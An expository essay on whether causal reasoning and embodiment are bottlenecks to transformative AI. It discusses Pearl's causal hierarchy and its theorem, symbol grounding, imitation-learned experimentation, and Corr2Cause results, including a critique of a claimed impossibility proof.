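# Causal reasoning and embodiment as claimed bottlenecks to transformative AI

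## The two claims and what a bottleneck would be

Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if someone changed something, or what would have happened had the past gone differently. Embodiment means having a body that senses the world and acts in it. Some researchers think that today's artificial intelligence (AI) lacks one or both, and that it will not become general, or will not transform society, until it has them. They usually make this claim about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, in most cases, train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

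On this view the missing ability is a bottleneck, meaning that transformative AI needs it, current methods lack it, and further progress of the same kind will not soon supply it. An argument for a bottleneck has to show all three. An ability that machines lack is not a bottleneck if transformative AI does not need it, or if larger models will soon have it.

### Transformative AI and human-level AI

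In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation behind that work, later stressed the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it had in mind, which it distinguished from looser talk of a fourth industrial revolution.

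Because the definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one that a system can meet by any of several routes:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
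- It could be a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

These routes depend on bodies to very different degrees. Many of the world's jobs consist of lifting, building, cleaning and caring for people. Much of science is done at a desk, though somebody has to run the experiments. A system can interpret surveillance data without a body.

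Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a different target from transformative AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, and they distinguish AGI from what they call "economy-level AI".

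A system could be transformative without being human-level. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as a whole, but remains poor at much else. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says some scholars adopted the term "transformative AI" because of this possibility. A human-level system that isn't transformative is less likely but conceivable. Karnofsky expected that human-level AI would "likely (though not definitely)" be transformative, and a machine that matched an educated adult but cost ten times the adult's salary to run might change little. According to a university news release by Johnson, four academics at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) argue that LLMs already are AGI and that intelligence doesn't require profitability.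 If they are right, AGI arrived before any new industrial revolution.

The difference matters because most bottleneck arguments are about AGI. For example, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires embodiment, and that a language-only system would not convince anyone that it had reached AGI. Even if they are right about both, this limits transformative AI only if nothing short of AGI can transform the economy.

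### Three questions about a sleeping pill

Suppose a woman keeps a sleep diary for 100 nights. She sleeps an average of 5.6 hours on the 50 nights she takes a sleeping pill and 6.4 hours on the other 50.

She can ask which things occur together. She sleeps less on nights when she takes a pill, and that pattern is good enough for prediction. A friend who notices the empty packet in the morning can expect her to be tired.

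She can also ask what will happen if she takes a pill tonight. On average she sleeps less on nights when she takes one, which seems like a reason not to, but she takes them mostly when she is worried, and worry shortens her sleep. The averages look quite different once she sorts the nights by whether she was worried.

| | With the pill | Without the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Worried nights | 40 nights, 5 hours | 10 nights, 4 hours |
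| Calm nights | 10 nights, 8 hours | 40 nights, 7 hours |

On worried and calm nights alike, the pill goes with an extra hour of sleep. The overall averages show less sleep with the pill only because most pill nights are worried nights. Worry is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. In this case it makes a helpful pill look harmful. If she never wrote down when she was worried, a diary of a million nights would mislead her as badly as a diary of 100. If she did record her worries, she could compare nights with and without the pill on which she was equally worried, though she would still have to hope that no other hidden cause is at work. Alternatively, she could toss a coin each evening to decide whether to take the pill, so that her worries no longer influence the choice.

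Finally, she can ask what would have happened if she had acted differently. Last Tuesday she was worried, took the pill and slept four hours. Would she have slept longer without it? If the pill adds an hour on average, she might guess that she would have slept three. But Tuesday was a poor night even compared with other worried nights when she took the pill. A car alarm may have woken her, or the pill itself may have kept her awake that night. The answer depends on what happened that particular night, which no experiment can repeat.

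Questions of this last kind are counterfactuals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three questions in a hierarchy and argues that answers at one level do not by themselves settle questions at the next. This raises a worry about LLMs, because the text they learn from seems to be a very large diary that other people kept.

### Where the embodiment claim comes from

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, the view's supporters agree on little except that traditional cognitive science, which treats thought as computation over internal symbols, has underrated the body.

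The argument in robotics was practical. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute ran from 1966 to 1972, photographed its surroundings, built a symbolic description of them and computed a plan before moving. Some tasks took it days. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dropped the symbolic description, and his slogan was that a robot can "use the world as its own model". In his robot Allen, sensors connected directly to three competing behaviours: avoiding obstacles, wandering at random and heading for a chosen target. The competition between them produced flexible movement with no built-in internal map.

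Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry defines unknown words using other unknown words, so looking them up only leads to more words the learner doesn't understand. Harnad thought the task was difficult but possible for someone who already has a language and some experience of the world, since codebreakers do something similar. He thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language.

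Harnad's proposed solution is to connect words to the senses. Internal copies of what reaches the eye let a creature tell two horses apart. Learned detectors pick out the features that horses share and that mules and donkeys lack, and the word "horse" is attached to the output of such a detector. Once enough words are connected to the senses this way, a learner can learn others from descriptions. Harnad was criticizing rule-based symbol systems, and he suggested neural networks as the natural way to learn the detectors. LLMs are an awkward case for his argument because they are neural networks whose basic training material consists only of symbols.

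Psychologists and philosophers then applied the idea to human thought. Francisco Varela and his co-authors held that cognition arises from a living organism's sensing and moving, an approach known as enactivism. In *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) summarises his own theory with the example of a dog: meeting a dog leaves traces in the brain's systems for perception, movement and emotion, and thinking about dogs later partly replays them. Experiments give this some support, since reading "kick" produces activity in brain areas that control kicking. Mahon and Caramazza reply that the activity may spread from the word's meaning to its associations without being part of the meaning. That dispute is still open, but it concerns how human brains work, and a machine might develop the same abilities in another way.

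This tradition is in tension with the causal claim. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called some mental tasks "representation-hungry", meaning that nobody can do them through sensory contact with their surroundings alone, and counterfactual reasoning is one of their examples. Tuesday night without the pill never happened, so no sensor can detect it. If AI must master counterfactuals, it needs an internal model of the world, which Brooks thought his robots could do without.

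### Body, senses and feedback

Arguments for embodiment often treat a physical body, sensory data and feedback from action as a single package. They come apart.

| Case | Physical body | Sensory data | Feedback from its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot learning to stack cups | yes | yes | yes |
| A network trained on recorded video | no | yes | no |
| A program that runs code and reads the error messages | no | no | yes |

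Harnad's argument implies that AI needs sensory data, as does that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who wants models to learn from video. Brooks wanted AI systems to have bodies. Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, because a program acting in an operating system or a database also has to plan with incomplete information and deal with the effects of its actions.

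In *Position*, a paper calling for embodied AI, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand it, and that LLMs pick up correlations in sequences and were not built to grasp causes. Their main evidence is a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein placed two kittens in a carousel. Both kittens received the same visual input, but only one controlled the carousel. That kitten's vision developed normally and the passive one's did not. Since both kittens had bodies and eyes, the result is evidence for the importance of feedback, but it concerns kittens' vision, which is some way from reasoning in general. The paper also counts a network router as embodied if it senses traffic, adjusts it and learns from the result. Under a definition this broad, the claim that AI needs embodiment means only that it needs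 feedback, which software can have without a robot.

The other side also has a weak example. Chen and his co-authors cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence does not require motor ability. But Hawking could see and hear, and he had grown up able to walk and handle things. His case shows that a mind can keep working with very little movement, but it doesn't show that one could form that way.

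### How language models and agents learn

An LLM begins as a network with millions or billions of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. Developers have it predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the check can be whether the solution is correct or the code runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.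 The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result as input, and this repeats until the task is done.

The description of LLMs as passive observers therefore fits the first stage best, though even there the text includes reports of experiments that people ran. Reinforcement learning and tool use both supply feedback from action. For example, an agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again has performed a small experiment. But the weights usually stay fixed while people use a model, so what an agent learns lasts only while it stays in the input or in saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and name long-term memory, not causation or embodiment, as perhaps the most significant bottleneck in 2025 models.

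### How strong a bottleneck?

Hendrycks and colleagues liken a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. They say that workarounds, such as giving a model a very long input to make up for its missing memory, create an illusion of generality. That is a fair objection when defining human-level cognition, but for transformative AI a workaround is as good as the missing ability if it is reliable and affordable. People can also fill a gap, for example when a technician carries out an experiment that an AI system designed.

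So it matters how much a critic is claiming. The strongest version, the impossibility claim, is that present methods cannot acquire the ability at all, however much data and computing power developers add. It would be refuted if even one system trained in the ordinary way clearly showed the ability on problems whose answers it could not have memorised. A failed test supports the claim only weakly, because the next model may pass. A mathematical proof of impossibility would be better support, if its assumptions match how developers train these systems.

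The more modest claim is that present methods can acquire the ability, but only with vast amounts of data or without becoming reliable enough to depend on. A single success can't settle this claim. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a task of 100 independent steps without error only about 37% of the time; at 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. It would count against the claim if error rates and data needs fell from one generation of models to the next, towards the level of people who do the same work, and if these gains held up when testers reworded the problems or changed the setting.

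The physical-work claim is that machines lack the ability, but only physical work needs it. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that come easily to people, such as grasping and walking, are among the hardest to give a machine. The claim would no longer hold if robots did unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar buildings about as dependably and cheaply as people, because machines would then have the ability. It would also be wrong if software agents kept failing at desk work, such as planning an experiment, because they lacked a physical understanding that no amount of text had given them. If the claim is true, it describes a bottleneck only on those of Karnofsky's routes that depend on physical labour.

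## Pearl's ladder of causation

Pearl expresses the sleep diarist's three questions as three kinds of probability. This makes it possible to prove when answers to one kind of question are enough to answer another kind. The resulting theorem is the most rigorous support for the claim that causal reasoning is a bottleneck. Whether the theorem applies to language models depends on what kind of data text is.

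### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having observable variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, one equation for each observable variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The equations run only from cause to effect. Pearl complained in a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, that ordinary algebra is symmetric, so it cannot express that a coming storm lowers the barometer and not the other way round. A structural causal model expresses this by including the storm in the barometer's equation but leaving the barometer out of the storm's.

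Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a game with two dice. The players see only X, the sum of the dice, and Y, the first die minus the second. The dice are background variables. Y is 0 whenever the dice match, which happens one time in six.

Level one of the hierarchy, which Pearl calls seeing, consists of ordinary conditional probabilities, written P(y | x). They give the chance that Y is y among the cases where X happens to be x. For example, suppose two dice are rolled, X is their sum and Y is the difference between them. If the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

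Level two is doing, written P(y | do(x)). The do-operator stands for an intervention, which replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the person running the game announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The announcement doesn't affect the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6. A randomised trial estimates such probabilities, as the diarist's evening coin toss would.

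Level three, imagining, deals with probabilities such as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Calculating it means keeping only the states of the background variables that fit what happened, setting X to x, and solving the equations again.

The same authors give a medical example that uses all three levels. In their imaginary population, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot observe resistance directly, but nearly all resistant patients develop high blood pressure and no one else does. Doctors usually prescribe the drug when they find high blood pressure.

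| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Seeing | How many of those who did not take it survived? | 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Doing | How many would survive if nobody took it? | 40% |
| Imagining | Of those who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | 2% |
| Imagining | Of those who went without it and survived, how many would have survived with it? | 11% |

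Giving the drug to everyone would cut survival from 44% to 25%, even though the hospital's records make it look lifesaving. The doctors achieve the 44% by choosing which patients to treat. The last two rows show that they chose well, since the drug would have saved almost none of the untreated patients who died and would have killed most of the untreated patients who lived. The equations are enough to compute every row, but the records alone are not.

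### Models that data cannot tell apart

In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X 90% of the time. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets X, and Y copies the hidden coin 90% of the time. Both models produce the same records, with X and Y both 1 in 45% of cases, both 0 in another 45%, and different in the remaining 10%. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 in both.

Now someone sets X to 1 by hand. In model A, Y copies that value, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9. In model B, Y still copies the hidden coin, which comes up 1 half the time, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Here X is like the barometer, because pushing the needle doesn't change the weather. A learner that had only observed pairs of values could not tell which model was right, however many pairs it had seen.

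An experiment would settle that question quickly, but some pairs of models also predict the same results for every experiment. Let X be whether a patient gets a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and N a hidden trait that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one model, the drug is useless and Y equals N. In the other, Y is X xor N, which equals 1 when X and N differ, so the drug cures patients whose N is 0 and stops patients whose N is 1 from recovering. A trial can't distinguish the two models, because both predict a recovery rate of one half with or without the drug.

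If the drug is useless, a patient who took it and recovered must have N = 1, and she would certainly have recovered without it. If Y is X xor N, she must have N = 0, and she certainly would not have recovered without it. The trial is compatible with both answers. Ibeling and Icard (2021) work out the same case with different labels in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, and find that under the xor model half the patients would recover if treated and not otherwise. That share is zero if the drug is useless.

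It is less clear that this ignorance would hold back a machine doing practical work. While N stays hidden, nobody can exploit the difference, since every rule for handing out the drug leads to 50% recovery. If a blood test revealed N, a trial that recorded the results would show the drug's two opposite effects, and the question would then be at level two. The questions that remain at level three are mostly about explanation, credit and blame in single cases. Courts need such judgements, and so does an engineer who wants to know why a particular bridge fell. Even there, experiments often narrow the answer. If 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% without it, the drug must make the difference for at least 80% of patients, because no more than 10% would have recovered anyway.

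### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that pairs like these are the normal case. In their terms, a level "collapses" if complete knowledge of the level below settles every question on it. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses. For each level above the first, there is another model that matches the true one on everything at the level below but differs on something at that level.

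Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. If the variables depend on one another, another model can always fit the same observations with a single hidden variable that produces all of them while none affects any other, much as model B does for model A. If the variables look independent, another model can fit the same observations while containing an effect that they don't reveal. In one of the paper's examples, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records, yet treating everyone would raise recovery from a half to three quarters.

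The theorem includes the word "almost" because in some models, experiments (doing) are enough to determine the counterfactuals (imagining). If Y always copies X, for example, experiments reveal the equation itself, and all the counterfactuals follow from it. These exceptions have measure zero, which means that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

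This shows how rare the exceptions are, but not how much uncertainty remains in ordinary cases. Suppose that Y copies X 99% of the time, whichever value an experimenter gives X. The levels are now distinct, so the theorem applies. But experiments can still narrow the share of cases in which X makes the difference to between 98% and 99%. Real mechanisms also aren't random draws, and a line of computer code may well do the same thing every time.

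The theorem still allows causal inference from observational data when assumptions about the mechanism make up for the missing data. If worry is the sleep diarist's only confounder, she can average her sleep on worried and calm nights, weighted by how often each occurs. That gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 hours with the pill and 5.5 without, which is a level-two answer from level-one records. Ibeling and Icard note that observation alone is enough to recover the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the random disturbances do not follow a bell curve.

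Somebody still has to supply the assumptions, and they can't always be checked against data. Ibeling and Icard proved that no statistical test could verify any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experiments in general. Knowing the order of events doesn't remove the problem.

All of this applies to human scientists as much as to machines. A theorem that limits every learner cannot alone show that machines face a bottleneck that people escape. That conclusion also requires that people start with good causal assumptions and that trained networks cannot acquire them.

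The theorem also leaves open what a learner can do with data that already contain interventions. A corollary in the same paper is that answering questions at one level takes knowledge at that level or a higher one. The results of a randomised trial are level-two knowledge, even for a machine that had no part in the trial. They cover only the interventions tested, so a drug trial does not settle what a change of diet would do. But an LLM's training text contains reports of many interventions, so it is not purely observational data.

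### What Pearl has said about machine learning

In 2018 Pearl used the hierarchy to criticize the whole field. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said. When Quanta Magazine asked whether he was unimpressed, he replied that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He still thought that machine learning could not get past associations, and he called this a mathematical fact and not an opinion. In a technical paper that year, Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered beyond systems that learn only associations. His remedy was to give machines a model of their environment. He expected people to program the first such models, in perhaps ten years, and machines to propose and test their own later.

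Five years later, Pearl withdrew part of this in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with Dana Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, the popular account of the hierarchy. He said that ChatGPT made him "reconsider my proof" that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

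Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The puzzle asks whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT's first response began with a statement that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, its output included the explanation that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave the answer an A+.

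The theorem still held, but Pearl had given up the premise that everything a network learns from belongs to level one. He kept two reservations, one of which was that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. Someone who moved from firing squads to a problem about inoculations with the same structure would therefore have to coax it from scratch. "It won't generalize," he said. That is a prediction about behaviour, and it has to be tested on new problems because a single conversation about a published puzzle can't confirm or refute it.

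His other reservation concerned reinforcement learning, which he placed at "level one and three-fourths". He said a program that learns chess by playing finds out which of the moves it has tried work better, but can infer nothing about untried moves and can't predict the effect of doing two things together if it has only done each separately. The claim about untried moves is true of a program that keeps a separate tally for every move, but not of chess programs built on neural networks, which routinely rate positions that weren't in their training. The claim about combinations is sounder. Two drugs may each be safe alone but deadly together, and separate trials won't reveal this. But a pharmacologist who has only those trials also needs a theory of how the drugs work to predict their combined effect, and that theory is again an assumption from outside the data.

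A 2023 LessWrong forum post, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, welcomed the retraction and argued that it should go further. According to the post, a sufficiently powerful learner can pick up causation from records of what people knew, what they decided, what they did and what resulted, and it can also learn from its own actions. One commenter asked how Pearl thinks humans get causal information. Pearl had answered this in the interview, saying that people are born with a causal template and update it. Nothing in the hierarchy rules out a trained network acquiring such a template, so the disagreement is about what training produces.

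By January 2026 Pearl's complaint was narrower. On Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he called LLMs tremendously impressive and "a step", but he did not think they had brought AGI much closer, and he cited mathematical limits that are "not crossable by scaling up". He said LLMs summarise world models that people have written and put on the web, and do not discover such models directly from data. In medicine, for example, an LLM works from what doctors wrote about a hospital's figures on treatments and outcomes rather than from the figures themselves, and the doctors already had a model of the disease. When Harris asked whether developers could put the data in as well, Pearl answered that causation does not follow from correlation.

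This is a weaker reply to Harris than it seems, because the defect is in the records. Raw records of who got which treatment would mislead a doctor with no other knowledge just as badly, as the example of the resistant patients shows. An AI agent that runs experiments collects level-two data for itself, and Pearl had largely granted this in 2023 when he discussed reinforcement learning. His complaint is serious if LLMs can only repeat causal models that somebody has already written down.

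### Causal parrots

The 2023 preprint *Causal Parrots*, by Zečević, Willig and colleagues, examines that possibility. A sentence such as "it gets colder as you climb" reports a causal fact. A network that has read many such sentences learns which words go together, and will output that a mountain top is colder than the valley. It has learned a correlation between the world's causal structure and the way people describe it. Zečević and colleagues therefore argue that LLMs "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", and they expected that causal ability would not generalise.

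The parrot argument explains how an LLM could pass Pearl's firing-squad test without reasoning about it, but it is less convincing as an argument that LLMs always work this way. A medical student also learns most causal facts from sentences, and what matters is how the student then handles an unfamiliar case. The parrot argument predicts that LLMs will do well on causal relations described in text and fail on new ones.

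Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested a prediction of this kind. They asked whether an agent could "learn to be a scientist by only reading a textbook" of other people's experiments, and then discover something not in the book. They reasoned that in training the agent only has to learn a procedure for finding causal structures, which it can apply to new structures later, when it is able to act.

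### Learning to experiment by imitation

Their simplest experiment was a game with five variables, A to E. Each round connects the variables in a new causal network, with new connection strengths and noise levels. The player first gets five moves to explore. Each move sets one variable to 4 or −4 and shows what happens to the rest. The player then learns which variable to make as large as possible.

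The researchers wrote an expert program that tried each variable in turn, worked out the network and chose the best move. The learning agent never played during training. It only learned to predict the expert's next move from records of the expert's games. In all of those records, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. The researchers then let the agent play on networks in which D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to maximise E.

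The agent earned close to the best possible reward. Simple rules of thumb could have earned some of that by luck, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of several such rules, such as repeating whichever move had given the highest value or picking the variable that correlated best with the target. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that set in training.

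When the researchers replaced the agent's exploration moves with observation, in both training and testing, it did much worse, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy. It also did worse when its training data was less varied. The original records covered 1,277 network structures. With 428, the agent still coped with some new networks, but less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of memorising its training examples. When trained on linear networks and tested on nonlinear ones, it still earned over 75% of the best possible reward.

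Lampinen and colleagues also tried a game with images, in which a player wins by picking the object that is unique in some respect. In one version, the winning object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so, as with models A and B, no number of examples could show which feature mattered. The researchers trained some agents to predict written explanations as well, which credited a particular feature such as shape. When these agents were later tested with no object unique in all three features, those whose explanations mentioned shape chose by shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture. The explanations had supplied information that was missing from the observations. In 2018 Pearl had objected that learning systems make no "reference to the world outside the data", and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide it.

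The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers put a simplified version of the object game into words. The model read four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It then had to experiment in a new round to find that a third feature, such as texture, mattered instead. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

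This result counts against the flat prediction of no generalisation, and so against the strongest form of the bottleneck claim, but the game was very small, with three objects and three features to test. The researchers also chose each set of examples as the best of ten candidates, using practice rounds that left out the feature they meant to test. The result was fragile. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did drastically worse on texture, apparently because no example showed an expert failing twice and going on to a third test.

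None of these results contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training records were full of interventions. "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational," Lampinen and colleagues write, and an experiment reported in a scientific paper still provides interventional data to a reader who did not run it. A system that learned passively is therefore not necessarily stuck at level one. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies, and they point out that confounding is a problem for human scientists too.

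They also acknowledge that the networks were small and had no feedback loops, that few experiments were possible, and that each agent had exactly the inputs and outputs its game required. The agents also copied a method of experimenting that someone else had designed, rather than having to invent one.

They also raise a difficulty from a theoretical analysis by Ortega and colleagues, that an expert may act on information the record omits. If a doctor prescribes a drug because of something she saw in the patient's face and did not write down, an imitator learns the prescription without the reason. The record in the five-variable game held everything the expert had used, but written accounts of real experiments often leave out the hunch that led to the experiment and most of the failed attempts.

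## Written tests of causal inference

The parrot argument holds that LLMs only repeat causal facts they have read. If so, they should fail at problems they can't solve by repeating a fact, such as those that use letters in place of the names of drugs and diseases. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses problems of this kind in a test called Corr2Cause. Each item describes two to six variables, stating which correlate, which are independent, and which become independent once the values of others are known. The model has to decide whether a claim, such as "A directly causes B", follows from this information.

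### What follows from a correlation

Suppose A and B are independent but each correlates with C. A and B would correlate if one affected the other through C, or if C caused both. The only possibility left is that A and B both cause C. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank may be independent, but each correlates with a car not starting.

This argument draws a causal conclusion from observations without contradicting the causal hierarchy theorem, because it also relies on two assumptions. The first, stated in every item, is that the variables form a closed system, which rules out hidden causes. Jin and colleagues also assume that no correlation disappears by coincidence, as one would if two opposite effects cancelled exactly.

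Suppose A and B correlate, both correlate with C, and A and B become independent once C is known. These facts fit a chain, in which A causes C and C causes B, but they also fit a fork, in which C causes both A and B. In a chain, A could be a fair coin, with C copying A 90% of the time and B copying C 90% of the time. In a fork, C could be the coin, with A and B each copying it 90% of the time. All three variables then agree in 81% of cases in both structures, and every other combination of values is also as common in one as in the other. Neither "A causes B" nor "C causes A" follows from these facts, so the correct answer to each claim is "no", even though either might be true.

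The chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences and so can fit exactly the same observations. The graph in which A and B both cause C is not equivalent to them, because it makes A and B independent. An average of 2.66 of the graphs behind Corr2Cause fit each set of correlations, and the correct answer is "yes" only if the claim is true in every graph that fits.

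A conventional computer program, the PC algorithm, can solve these problems, and Jin and colleagues based their dataset on it. The algorithm links every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent or become independent given others. It then marks the common effects and fills in any other arrows whose direction is forced. An agent that can write and run code could use the same procedure, so a low score on Corr2Cause matters for transformative AI mainly if it reflects a wider weakness.

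### Scores on Corr2Cause

A model that always answered "no" would get about 85% of the test's questions right. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which would give that model zero. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true claims to which it answers "yes".

GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. Jin and colleagues put random guessing at 20.4, but one of the GPT-3 models scored 26.4 by answering "yes" every time. Only about one in five of GPT-4's "yes" answers was correct.

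The researchers then fine-tuned several models, training them further on examples of this one task. With about 200,000 examples, the score of LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, rose from 26.8 to 92.0. It fell to 53.9 when the researchers reversed the alphabet in the test items, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 56.4 when they reworded the claims instead. GPT2-Large fell from 94.3 to 32.0 when the letters changed, whereas a system that had learned the rules of causal inference would have scored about the same.

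The networks may have had a shortcut, because the dataset avoids causal loops by letting arrows run only from earlier variables to later ones. Alphabetical order was therefore probably a clue to the direction of causation. The networks must have learned more than this, since the best of them, RoBERTa-Large, still scored above 70 on direct causes, common causes and common effects after the change of letters. It did worst on indirect causes, where its score on one type of claim fell from 97 to 29. This drop shows that this kind of training can produce a brittle mixture of rules and shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out better results from other training.

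There is little evidence about newer models, and it conflicts. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports scores of 34.2 for GLM-5.1 and 32.8 for Qwen3-30B, both of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. It gives no score for any GPT, Claude or Gemini model newer than GPT-4. It also cites a 2025 study by Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar in which two other reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did well without fine-tuning.

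GLM-5.1 was right on only 37.5% of items in a test where most answers are "no", so it must have wrongly answered "yes" on at least two-fifths of all the items. A model would do this if it answered whether a claim could be true instead of whether it must be true. Roy and Parbhoo also leave it unclear which items they used. They describe a test set of 7,524 items, but Jin and colleagues' test set has 1,162, and 7,524 is the number of five-variable items in Jin and colleagues' training set.

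### A claimed proof that the failure is fundamental

Roy and Parbhoo argue that more data and larger models won't help, and offer a proof they call the kernel obstruction theorem. If it applied to LLMs in general, it would support the impossibility claim, the strongest version of the bottleneck argument.

The theorem is about systems that turn each input into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and score it with a weighted sum of those features. Such a system can answer a question by scoring the question together with each possible answer and choosing the answer with the higher score. If two inputs have almost the same features, their scores must be close unless the weights are enormous. Roy and Parbhoo express this as

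s⁺ − s⁻ ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong answers, B is a limit on the size of the weights, κ is a limit on the size of the features, and δ measures how far the features of the two inputs point in different directions. If B and κ are both 1 and δ is 0.005, the gap between the scores can't exceed 0.1.

They then estimate that δ is inversely proportional to the square of the number of variables, because the list of correlations gets longer as variables are added while the text that separates the right answer from the wrong one stays the same length. Doubling the number of variables would therefore halve the largest possible gap.

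All this assumes fixed features. Researchers call training "lazy" when it changes a network so little that its features stay nearly the same. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that the theorem can fail to apply when training isn't lazy, and they cite work showing that networks can't learn new features through lazy training. The first stage of an LLM's training starts from random weights, and it is hard to see how a network could learn a language from there without learning new features. The assumption is more plausible for light fine-tuning of a finished model, so the theorem limits at most one way of adapting LLMs.

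Even for lazy training, the argument would also rule out tasks that don't involve causal reasoning, because the estimate of δ depends only on how much text the two inputs share. A long novel followed by "yes" and the same novel followed by "no" are also nearly identical, so by the same reasoning no lazily trained system could learn to report whether the hero dies. The theorem also limits only the size of the gap between the scores, and a system that scores the right answer slightly higher still gets the question right.

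The proof also has a gap, because it works only if the two lists of features have the same overall size, which Roy and Parbhoo don't require. If one input's features are double the other's, δ is zero, but a weighted sum can easily separate them.

Their main example is also mistaken. They use a chain and a fork to illustrate graphs that a model should tell apart using correlations, and they state that the two are not Markov equivalent. The two are equivalent, as the coin example shows, so no reasoner could tell them apart on that evidence. Corr2Cause doesn't require this, since it counts a claim as valid only if it holds in both graphs.

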